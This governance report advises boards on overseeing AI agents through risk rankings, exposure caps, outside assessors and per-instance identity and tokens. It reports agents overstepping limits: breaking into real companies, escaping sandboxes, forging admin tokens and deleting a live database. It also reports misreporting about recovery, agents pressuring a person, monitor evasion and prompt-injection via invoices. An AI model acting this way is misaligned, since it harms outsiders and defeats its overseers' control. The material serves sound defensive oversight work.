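A large company may have hundreds of agents, and a page listing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. Management should rank them by the harm they could do and show only the top of the list, with a count of the rest. Whoever ranks the agents decides which ones directors see, so the committee should sometimes ask to see those ranked just below the cutoff.

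Alerts that staff closed without acting should have their own entry because they are easy to leave out. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June, staff advised that the run did not need to stop. An ordinary report might have listed that alert as resolved or omitted it. If management can't fill in one of the other lines, such as how long a stop takes, it should say so on the page.

### Management, internal audit and outside assessors

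A board gets most of its information from management, which has the best access to the facts and the most reason to present them favorably. Blue Bell's managers told the board about a good audit but not about the listeria. The problem at OpenAI may have been more innocent, because the leaders handling incidents didn't have all the facts themselves, and even an honest manager can give the board an incomplete report.

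Internal auditors can check the page against the company's own systems. They could pick twenty alerts that staff had closed without acting, read the evidence and ask whoever closed each one why. At OpenAI, such a check in early July would have had a fair chance of finding the June alert. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and few have the skills to judge whether a model is behaving dangerously. This lack of skills is more serious at a developer than at a deployer, whose auditors mostly won't need them because credentials, payment limits and stopping times are close to what auditors already test.

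Developers have begun to fill this gap with outsiders. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings about the intrusion, and also worked with METR and Redwood Research, but all three came in after the damage was done. Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have let outside assessors work inside their companies on a continuing basis.

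In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

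Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank examiner works for a government agency that the bank cannot dismiss, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it. OpenAI's agreed scopes raise a different concern, because an assessor limited to commercial products would have missed the July tests. Both companies also rely on METR, so any blind spot in its methods would affect both boards.

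Redactions can protect trade secrets and customers' data in the public version of an assessment, but there is no good reason to apply them to the copy directors read. A developer's board should receive each outside assessor's full report directly, along with a list of what management removed from the public version and why. Directors should also meet the assessors without executives present, as audit committees commonly do with financial auditors. Otherwise, the board may see only management's summary of the assessment.

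A deployer's board is unlikely to get such access to a developer, but it can read what the assessors publish and ask how its own company would have fared. After another company's faulty software update caused worldwide outages in 2024, for example, Gecht asked the two public companies on whose boards he sits how they would avoid the same thing. One result was a review of their crisis plans.

### The White House deadlines

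On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines are for carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

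The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the audit standards exist. A board that approves an auditor in December should therefore make sure the contract lets the auditor examine internal tests and unreleased models, whatever the standards turn out to require. It should also let the auditor speak directly with the directors.

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline will probably not break any law. The standards could still matter in court. They might give directors something like the baseline Akin finds missing for AI, and a board that knew its company fell short of them would struggle to claim that nobody had warned it.

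### Who can halt work at OpenAI and Anthropic

A well-informed board also needs the power to stop dangerous work. At OpenAI, this power belongs mainly to the Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the attorney general said the committee can order safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

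This is a real power over products, but the model that did most of the damage in July was not being prepared for release. The committee could perhaps have halted the tests as a safety measure, but only if it knew what was happening, and there is no public sign that it did. The first priority is therefore to keep the committee better informed. Giving it explicit power over internal training and testing is a close second.

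The committee is only partly independent. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and is only an observer on the company's. In October 2025 Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a company director, so nearly everyone else who could back the committee in a dispute also answered for the company's commercial success. However, the attorney general's terms require the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security. Outsiders cannot easily tell how this arrangement works under pressure. When the Associated Press asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to say.

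Anthropic has a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), so they have less to gain from a fast release than an executive with shares does. Their main power is to choose directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. This could change how cautious the company is over several years, but it is far too slow to stop a test that went wrong the same day. The board therefore needs its own authority to order a halt and its own source of warnings.

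The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing the board majority. If "almost everything" includes amending the trust's powers, the founders could weaken the body that is supposed to be independent of them. The first thing to check when judging the trust is therefore who has to agree to an amendment.

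## Questions to ask about catastrophic failures

A board needs to know which agents it might have to halt, so it should first ask management for a list of every agent the company runs, the person responsible for each one, and the worst thing each agent could do with its credentials. Directors can then ask harder questions about the few agents that could do the most harm.

### The inventory

Solway and Flynn describe an imaginary company that has no such list. The chief operating officer has sponsored one AI system, the chief information officer has approved another, and business units have released chatbots of their own. When a customer complains, no executive can say which models the company uses, who approved them or who can shut them down.

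Sharma recommends searching for "shadow" agents, which employees have built informally, and considers them a bigger risk than AI from vendors. Sharma gives no figures for that ranking, but a company can't shut down an agent in an emergency if nobody knows it exists. Asking managers to list their agents will miss many of these. Internal auditors can instead check the credentials the company has issued, its bills from model providers, and existing software that vendors have updated with agent features.

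Management then has to rank what it finds. EY's *How should boards respond when their AI has a ‘heartbeat’* (2026) suggests sorting agents by their permissions, from those that can only read to those that can take high-risk actions. This method can sort hundreds of agents quickly, but it can miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination. The payments agent would rank near the top because its mistakes are hard to reverse. Once a fraudster has moved the money on, the bank may not be able to recover it.

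Managers can get the ranking wrong if they record what they have told an agent to do instead of what it is able to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. The project was under a code freeze, so nothing in the live system should have changed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction. According to SaaStr, Replit's apps at the time used a single database for both testing and live customers, so an agent experimenting with code could always reach real data.

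The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it manually, so the damage was far smaller than it first looked. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for testing and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the test database. The case suggests that the inventory should list an action as reversible only if staff have reversed it in a test, regardless of what the agent says.

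### Eight questions for the agents that could do serious harm

| Question | Evidence in a good answer | Sign of an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much could the agent lose before a person stops it? | A sum that uses measured times, with the date of the test | "We'd catch it quickly" |
| What do our agents share that could make them fail together? | A list of shared models, credentials and suppliers, with the agents that depend on each | A separate assessment of every agent and nothing else |
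| How could the agent meet its target and still do harm? | A second measure that would get worse if this happened | Only figures for savings or speed |
| What could an attacker make it do? | Results of recent attempts to trick it, including those that worked | A security certificate |
| Whom could it hurt outside the company? | Named groups, and how the company would find out and tell them | "Nobody has complained" |
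| What has nearly gone wrong? | Recent cases, and how staff searched for them | "Nothing to report" |
| What would stop working without it? | The date of the last trial without the agent, and how much work people got through | The supplier's promise of reliability |
| What would make us withdraw it? | Written conditions, and the name of the person who must act on them | "We'd decide case by case" |

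### The largest loss before a person steps in

For the payments agent, the exposure is a simple product:

loss = payments per minute × value of each payment × minutes to detect, decide and stop

Suppose the company times a drill from the first bad payment. Staff take 10 minutes to notice the problem, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the agent. At 30 payments a minute of $20,000 each, the company could lose $600,000 a minute, or $18 million over the full 30 minutes. The sample board page for this agent showed $6 million because that figure was based on a total of 10 minutes. A team that times only part of the process can understate the exposure by this much without meaning to.

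Half of the $18 million leaves while people are deciding whether to stop the agent. If letting the manager on duty stop it without asking anyone cuts the decision to one minute, the exposure falls to $9.6 million. The only drawback is some unnecessary interruptions.

A cap on total payments reduces the exposure much more. Suppose the company allows at most $1 million in any rolling hour. Before each payment, the software adds up everything the agent has paid in the previous 60 minutes and blocks the payment if it would take the total over $1 million. An agent paying at full speed would reach the cap after 50 payments, in one minute and 40 seconds, and could send nothing more until the first of those payments was an hour old. Staff need only 30 minutes to stop the agent, so the exposure falls from $18 million to $1 million.

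The word "rolling" matters because if the cap resets on the clock hour, the agent can send 50 payments just before 10:00 and another 50 just after. The company would lose $2 million in three minutes and 20 seconds, even though the agent stayed within the cap in both hours. An attacker who knew about the reset could time a theft to exploit it.

Directors should also ask whether the cap covers all instances of the agent together. If ten instances each have a $1 million cap, the exposure is $10 million. Genuine payments also count towards the cap, so the finance team may reasonably ask for a higher one if it often pays more than $1 million of invoices in an hour. The board can then see how much exposure the more convenient cap would add.

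The sum depends heavily on the time it takes to detect a failure, which is the number a company knows least about. Drills only measure how quickly staff notice failures they have thought of. A thief who stays just under the cap could take about $24 million in a day if nobody notices. Some real failures have gone unnoticed for months. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests as early as April, and in August it found another case from January.

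Many harms aren't financial. A $500 payment to a supplier under sanctions could cause more trouble than a much larger mistake. Management can sometimes measure these harms in other units, such as customers or patients affected per minute. But an agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone could realistically stop it. For an action like that, the company has to rely on withholding the permission and keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

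The exposure sum can also be too low when agents are linked. An agent that adds suppliers to the books could accept a fake one, and the payments agent would then pay it without exceeding any of its limits. If the agents belong to different companies, no single company can control the whole problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. The exposure sum is most reliable for the first group, where the company can at least see and stop every agent.

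### What the agents share

In 2026, one supplier's mistakes helped lead models from at least three competing developers to break into real companies. The supplier, a security company called Irregular, runs simulated hacking tests for AI developers. In each test, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. For one test, Irregular's staff invented a company name without realising that it matched a real website's address. The test machines also had internet access that Irregular had not intended. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the same test affected several customers.

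On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins from this test and two others that Irregular had built. A week later, Meta disclosed that its model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

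Sabin also cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side could have assumed that the other was controlling internet access. A deployer and its software vendor can have the same misunderstanding, and a director can ask to see the document that assigns responsibility for each safeguard to one of them.

A company's agents may all run on the same model, use the same password store or get their updates from the same vendor. If management assesses them one at a time, each may look acceptable even though one bad update could affect them all. Directors therefore need a list of the shared components and, for each, every agent that would fail with it.

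### Teams of agents

Agents can also fail together because of how they divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

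No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to catch 95% of cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

The team consisted of one manager agent and eight coding agents that couldn't message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12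 to 17. A company therefore can't judge a team from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it harmed patients, or to try to fix the harm once they had discovered it. Across the models, the single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than the team, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, because there the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models and used one of them to label the agents' transcripts.

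Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and giving every agent the safety requirements in writing. Even with both measures, one model fell 8 points short on the news task. Management should be able to name who is responsible for a team's finished work and show that somebody has tested the team as a whole.

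### Success on the wrong measure

A director who saw only the cost figures would have preferred the more dangerous sepsis programs, because missing sepsis cases saves the cost of treating them. Solway and Flynn give a real example from Facebook, which ranked posts by how much people engaged with them. The company's own research warned that this could amplify divisive and angry content.

If the company judges the payments agent by the share of invoices it pays on time, the agent can improve its score by holding fewer invoices for review. Management should therefore also track how many invoices the agent holds and how many payments later turn out to be wrong. If the agent suddenly pays faster and holds almost nothing, someone should find out why before treating the change as an improvement.

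Sharma advises boards to examine an agent's objective because they can't examine thousands of small decisions. But a good objective won't help if an attacker takes control of the agent.

### Capture by an attacker

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without breaking into any system. EY gives the example of an agent that sorts email, updates customer cases and reads suppliers' webpages. One of those webpages contains instructions written to look like ordinary text, and the agent follows them and sends a customer's file to the wrong person. This is possible because the company's instructions and the attacker's both reach the model as text, and a model can't always distinguish between them.

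An attacker could send the payments agent an invoice with a note saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The agent would log in with its valid credential and pay the thief, so a security certificate for the accounting system would be irrelevant. Management should hire testers to send such invoices and report which ones the agent paid.

No test can cover every trick, so directors should also ask what an attacker could achieve after fooling the agent. The $1 million cap would still apply. If the company also waits a day before paying any new bank account and has a person confirm the account by phone, the attacker would probably get nothing.

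### Harm to outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes serious harm to organisations that had no part in its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database containing several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library that programmers use worldwide. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

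The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent has harmed nobody.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said the incidents caused no damage, that the model stopped once it determined the targets were real, and that it did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Stopping once is weak evidence that a model will stop again. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same incident, it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

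These models ran without the safeguards customers get, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the break-ins. Most deployers' agents could harm outsiders in more ordinary ways. The payments agent could send money to criminals, leak suppliers' bank details, or wrongly stop paying a small firm that can't survive a month without payment. A good answer names the outsiders at risk and explains how the company would warn them.

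### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have done serious harm but didn't, such as a run of false payments that a payment cap blocked. Management can report only the near misses that someone has found. Anthropic began searching its test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a batch of records that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

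Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A reviewer who sampled a few hundred runs would probably have seen none of them.

Automated monitors can miss them as well. Anthropic checked whether some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the situation as a simulation too. When management reports no near misses, directors should ask how many records staff searched, what they searched for and what that search could have missed. A rise in reported near misses after a better search does not necessarily mean the agent has become more dangerous.

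### Losing a service the company depends on

A company can also suffer badly when an agent stops. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that several major Australian companies are planning for agents to become a significant part of their workforce. Solway and Flynn imagine a bank that has built hundreds of processes on one vendor's agents within 18 months. When the price rises, leaving would mean rebuilding the processes, repeating the safety tests and retraining staff. They also mention that errors at OpenAI one day in April 2024 disrupted ChatGPT and companies that had built OpenAI's models into their work.

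Dependence also makes it harder to stop a dangerous agent. If nobody else can pay the suppliers, the manager on duty will hesitate, and the 15 minutes allowed for deciding could become an hour. Clerks would be far slower than the agent, so the fallback plan has to specify which suppliers to pay first. Staff should try the plan for a day, because it could easily rely on employees who have left or forgotten how to do the work.

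### What would make the company withdraw the agent

Managers should write down the conditions for withdrawing an agent in advance, when nobody is under pressure to meet a deadline. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the three incidents the next day. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its tests two days after it found that agents had taken over a company system.

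In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, announced that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations, and that it had contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. ABC News reports that one agent had invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The hour does not include the time before anyone noticed the problem, so a withdrawal plan can't make up for slow detection.

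The company might suspend the payments agent if it uses a credential nobody gave it, if a test of its stop mechanism fails, or if its behaviour changes and nobody can explain why within a day. The company might retire the agent permanently if the exposure stays above the board's limit after a set date. Each condition needs a named person who must act on it. The plan should also state what evidence the company would need to return the agent to service.

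### What other lists for directors leave out

Solway and Flynn's broad list of 30 issues includes ownership, reliance on a few suppliers, and agents that can do immediate harm. But it omits the largest loss that could occur before a person can intervene, and the conditions that would make the company withdraw an agent. It also gives energy use and copyright about as much space as it gives an agent that can destroy a database.

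EY's list is shorter and more useful for preventing catastrophic failure. EY advises boards to ask for five controls within 90 days, each assigned to a named executive, including limits on how fast an agent can make changes and how many it can make at once. The list leaves out how much loss those limits would still allow and whether several agents depend on the same component. Sharma proposes a drill in which managers must defend one of an agent's decisions as if in court. The drill would show whether the company can explain that decision, but not whether a hundred agents could fail together.

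Other advice puts purpose or ambition first. Sanatkumar (2026), in *Agentic AI*, a column for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, wishes more boards would ask whether they are adopting agents for the sake of the technology or for their customers. KPMG (2026) wants boards to encourage bold AI projects while keeping the risks under control. Boards also need to discuss whether an agent is worth having, which the eight questions about failure don't cover. But a company with an excellent reason for using the payments agent could still lose $18 million in half an hour.

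### Whether directors can judge the answers

Few directors could tell from a technical briefing whether a model is likely to behave dangerously, and a confident manager could mislead them without meaning to. Sanatkumar replies that directors don't need every technical detail but must understand the implications and boundaries of the company's choices. In *A practical guide to AI fluency for emerging directors*, the Australian Institute of Company Directors similarly advises that a director needs to know enough to "recognise a weak answer".

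This is a fair reply for most of the eight questions, because good answers to them are mostly amounts, times, names and dates. A director who has never seen the agent's code can ask when someone last timed a shutdown, and can send an internal auditor to watch the next one. Calculating the exposure requires only multiplication.

The objection is much stronger when the board needs to know why a model did something. Although Anthropic had the full transcripts and could rerun its models, in July it judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

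If a developer can misjudge its own model, a director can't tell from a slide whether management's explanation is right. It is more useful to ask what would limit the damage if the explanation were wrong. For the payments agent, the $1 million cap would limit it. A developer's board will often have no single limit that works as well, because the developer's models can do harm in ways nobody has listed. The board therefore relies more on its outside assessors.

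## Giving each agent an identity and limited authority

The $1 million cap on the payments agent applies to all its instances combined, so the software that enforces the cap must identify which payments come from that agent. The agent therefore needs its own name, which no person or other program uses, and a credential that proves its identity.

Suppose the company runs ten instances on one shared credential, and one of them pays a forged invoice. The payment records show the same name for all ten, so investigators can't tell from them which instance made the payment. Revoking the credential would also stop the nine that are working properly.

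An identity establishes only who is making a request. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether to grant it. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A company therefore has to set up both identity and authorisation.

### The credential OpenAI's agents shared

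According to OpenAI, its agents built their first message board in Artifactory, the internal package service, using only their shared credential and without exploiting any flaw. In June they used it as a starting point to obtain administrator rights.

Because agents shared the credential, revoking it to cut off those in the hacking test would also have cut off unrelated research. Investigators would have needed other evidence to tell which agent had used it.

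OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new work when it rebuilt the service, but the agents got out through other flaws. On 9 July the rebuilt service also issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. A token is a short piece of data that a program sends with its requests as a credential. An anonymous token is even less useful to an investigator than a shared credential, because it doesn't identify even a group of agents.

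On 19 July, agents running another model found Artifactory's signing key among material left over from the earlier attacks. A service uses its signing key to mark tokens as genuine, so the agents could now make new administrator tokens whenever they needed them. Cancelling individual tokens does little to stop anyone who has the key. Separate identities would have made OpenAI's agents easier to trace and to stop individually, but probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

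### Setting up an identity

The company starts by entering the agent in a register, with its purpose, the model it runs on and the name of one employee who answers for it. For the payments agent, this is the finance director. A team makes a poor owner because each member can assume that someone else is reviewing the agent. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also treats agents as identities in their own right.

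Each instance then gets its own identifier when it starts, such as "payments agent, instance 7". The model's name isn't enough, because one model can run as thousands of instances with different jobs. The identity service, which issues these identifiers, shouldn't rely on what an instance reports about itself. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a safer method used by SPIRE, a program that implements an open standard called SPIFFE. Before SPIRE issues an identity, it checks facts about the running program, such as the system account it runs under and the exact version of its software, so another program on the same machine can't get the payments agent's identity just by asking for it.

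Next, the instance needs credentials, which should last minutes and cover one task. Companies often give an agent a permanent key instead, because that is the fastest way to get it working. As NIST explains, such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and they work for anyone who has them. That is also why OpenAI's agents could use the Hugging Face credentials they found online. A safer token works only with a secret that stays with the instance. The instance signs every request with that secret, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

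The credential should also record who the agent is acting for, because this may not be its owner. The finance director is responsible for how the payments agent works in general, but its authority to pay suppliers may come from the accounts manager.

The company then limits which tools and data the agent can use and what amounts it can pay. Many systems grant permissions in broad categories, such as "make payments". A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much narrower ones, such as "pay this amount to this payee". The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to grant too much access. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that logs in to a server this way can use every tool on it. If the company puts "read invoice" and "change a supplier's bank details" on the same server, the payments agent can do both unless the company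 adds its own check.

The owner should review these permissions every few months, and whenever the agent's job changes, and remove any that the agent hasn't used. If the owner is leaving the company, it should appoint a new one before the current owner's last working day. When the company retires the agent, staff should revoke its credentials and check that they no longer work. Some services may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has a protocol that notifies those services of a revocation immediately, though this makes little difference for a token that lasts two minutes.

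### One invoice from start to finish

Suppose the company receives an invoice for $14,200. The agent pays it without anyone approving that particular payment, under a standing mandate signed by the accounts manager. The mandate lets the agent pay invoices of up to $20,000 if they match an approved purchase order and the supplier's bank account is already on file.

Instance 7 reads the invoice, finds the purchase order and asks the identity service for a token. The service checks in ordinary code that the mandate is still in force, that the amounts match and that nobody has already paid the invoice. It then issues a token with these contents:

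| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The accounts manager |
| Who is acting | Payments agent, instance 7 |
| Permitted action | One payment, for this invoice |
| Amount | $14,200 |
| Payee | The supplier's bank account on file |
| Where the token works | The company's payment gateway only |
| Expiry | Two minutes after issue |

The gateway is a program that checks the token and then instructs the bank. Only the gateway holds the bank credential, so an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it has still can't log in to the bank.

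If instance 7 requests $41,200, the gateway rejects the request. It does the same if a note hidden in the invoice leads the agent to name a different bank account. The token works once, only for instance 7, and expires after two minutes. Even a correct payment has to wait if it would take the hourly total over the $1 million cap. These checks work whether or not the model detects a problem.

If the bank connection is slow, the token might expire before the agent learns whether the payment went through. The agent would then ask for a new token and try again. The gateway therefore has to store the invoice number and check whether the first payment succeeded, or the supplier could be paid twice, for a total of $28,400.

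Issuing 30 tokens a minute takes a computer very little work. Otsuka and colleagues list the overhead of constant verification as an unsolved problem for very large fleets of agents, but it shouldn't be a problem for a company with one payments agent.

### When one agent passes work to another

Token exchange lets one token name both a person and the agent acting for them. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give one app limited access to an account held elsewhere. The agent presents its own credential along with the person's token, and the identity service issues a new token with the person in one field and the agent in another. If the agent reused the person's token, the records would show that the person had acted.

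This works well when the person has just logged in. But the accounts manager may have gone home hours before the invoice arrives, so the identity service in the example relies on a signed mandate. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, includes this kind of lasting authority among its example use cases.

Suppose instance 7 has to confirm that the goods arrived before it pays, and it gives this job to a second agent that reads warehouse records. The warehouse agent shouldn't receive the payment token. It should get a new token that names the accounts manager, the payments agent and the warehouse agent, and permits it to read one delivery record. If the warehouse agent passes part of the job to a third agent, that agent's token should permit the same or less. Engineers call this rule scope attenuation, and it prevents an agent from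 gaining a permission by asking another agent for help.

A company that runs all three agents can enforce the rule on its own, because one identity service issues every token and can block requests for wider permissions. But there is no finished standard for doing this. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove, by the third or fourth hand-over, which person authorised which agent to take a particular action. They also cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents. Until better tools exist, a board could reasonably ask management to keep delegation chains short for any agent that can move money.

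### Four ways to give an agent access

A company can also skip most of this work by letting the agent use an existing account, but an investigator will be able to prove much less afterwards. In the table, a service account is an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

| Choice | Cost | What an investigator can prove | What a revocation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows an employee's account | Almost nothing | Someone or something used the employee's account | The agent and the employee's own work |
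| Several agents share a service account | Very little, especially if the account already exists | One of the programs on the account acted | Every program on the account |
| Each agent has an identity | An owner, a register entry and separate permissions for each agent | Which agent acted, but not which instance | Every instance of that agent |
| Each instance has an identity | A service that constantly issues and expires credentials | Which instance acted and, if its token names a person, for whom | One instance |

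In Gravitee's survey, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% treated agents as independent identities. Gravitee sells software for managing this sort of access, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the pattern is plausible because letting an agent use an existing account takes only minutes to set up.

Fraud is harder to investigate when an agent uses an employee's account. If the payments agent uses the accounts manager's login and money goes missing, an honest manager can't prove that the agent did it. A manager who stole the money could also blame the agent. The agent also gets all of the manager's permissions, including those it doesn't need.

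*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case involving only ordinary shortcuts. A team on a tight deadline runs a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent awards contracts without competition and changes suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to piece events together from chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

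Giving each instance its own identity is worth the effort for agents near the top of management's risk ranking. An agent that only reads public documents usually needs just one identity, shared by all its instances. Staff can't issue the identities by hand because programs already far outnumber people in companies' systems. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity.

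Every agent also comes to depend on the identity service. If the service fails, payments stop. An attacker who gets its signing key can create any identity, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory's key. The company should therefore keep the key on a system that no agent can reach.

Strict rules can also backfire. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when a company blocks unregistered agents, employees move them to places nobody monitors, and that any strict rule has this problem. That seems too pessimistic for a single company, which can make registration quick. But if registering an agent takes a month, many employees will instead lend it a password, which takes a minute.

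### Where the standards stood in late 2026

A company can already buy or build much of what it needs for agents that stay inside its own systems. OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE both predate current agents, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses them together in production. A common way to describe agents, their instances and the authority passed between them is still unfinished.

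The OpenID Foundation has mostly described the problem so far. In comments to NIST in March, its members wrote that agents need fine-grained results from identity systems that are "still maturing" (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The foundation has also worked on a way to ask a person for approval by phone after an agent has started work. This suits occasional exceptions but is too slow for an agent that makes 30 payments a minute.

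NIST began in February with a draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that proposed a practical demonstration. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November that still described the demonstration as planned. Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse, which companies can apply to agents now. A set of design principles followed in October (Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description as a step still to come. ("SI" is the US administration's term for AI.)

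The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is also at an early stage. In April, the security section of one of the most complete drafts submitted to it read "TODO Security". At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, two working groups discussed a basic ambiguity in OAuth. Flanagan says OAuth doesn't distinguish precisely between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Another session dealt with tracing delegation between agents.

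The US government has the same difficulty with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

There is no single standard for agent identity, so a vendor that claims to meet "the standard" is overstating. A director can ask which standard the vendor means, and whether it covers each running instance of an agent and work that one agent passes to another.

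### Agents from other companies

The largest gaps appear when an agent deals with another company's agent. Suppose a supplier's billing agent sends the payments agent a message that the supplier has changed banks, along with a token from the supplier's identity service. The company may have no reason to trust that service, and the two companies may describe permissions in different terms. If the billing agent got its instructions from another agent, the company also can't check whether a person at the supplier authorised the change.

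Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and contact each other, helps only a little. Each agent publishes a card that lists its operator and abilities, and the operator can sign it. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no outsider verifies its claims. They also found no standard for matching two companies' records of the same handover, and no country with a legal framework that settles who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm.

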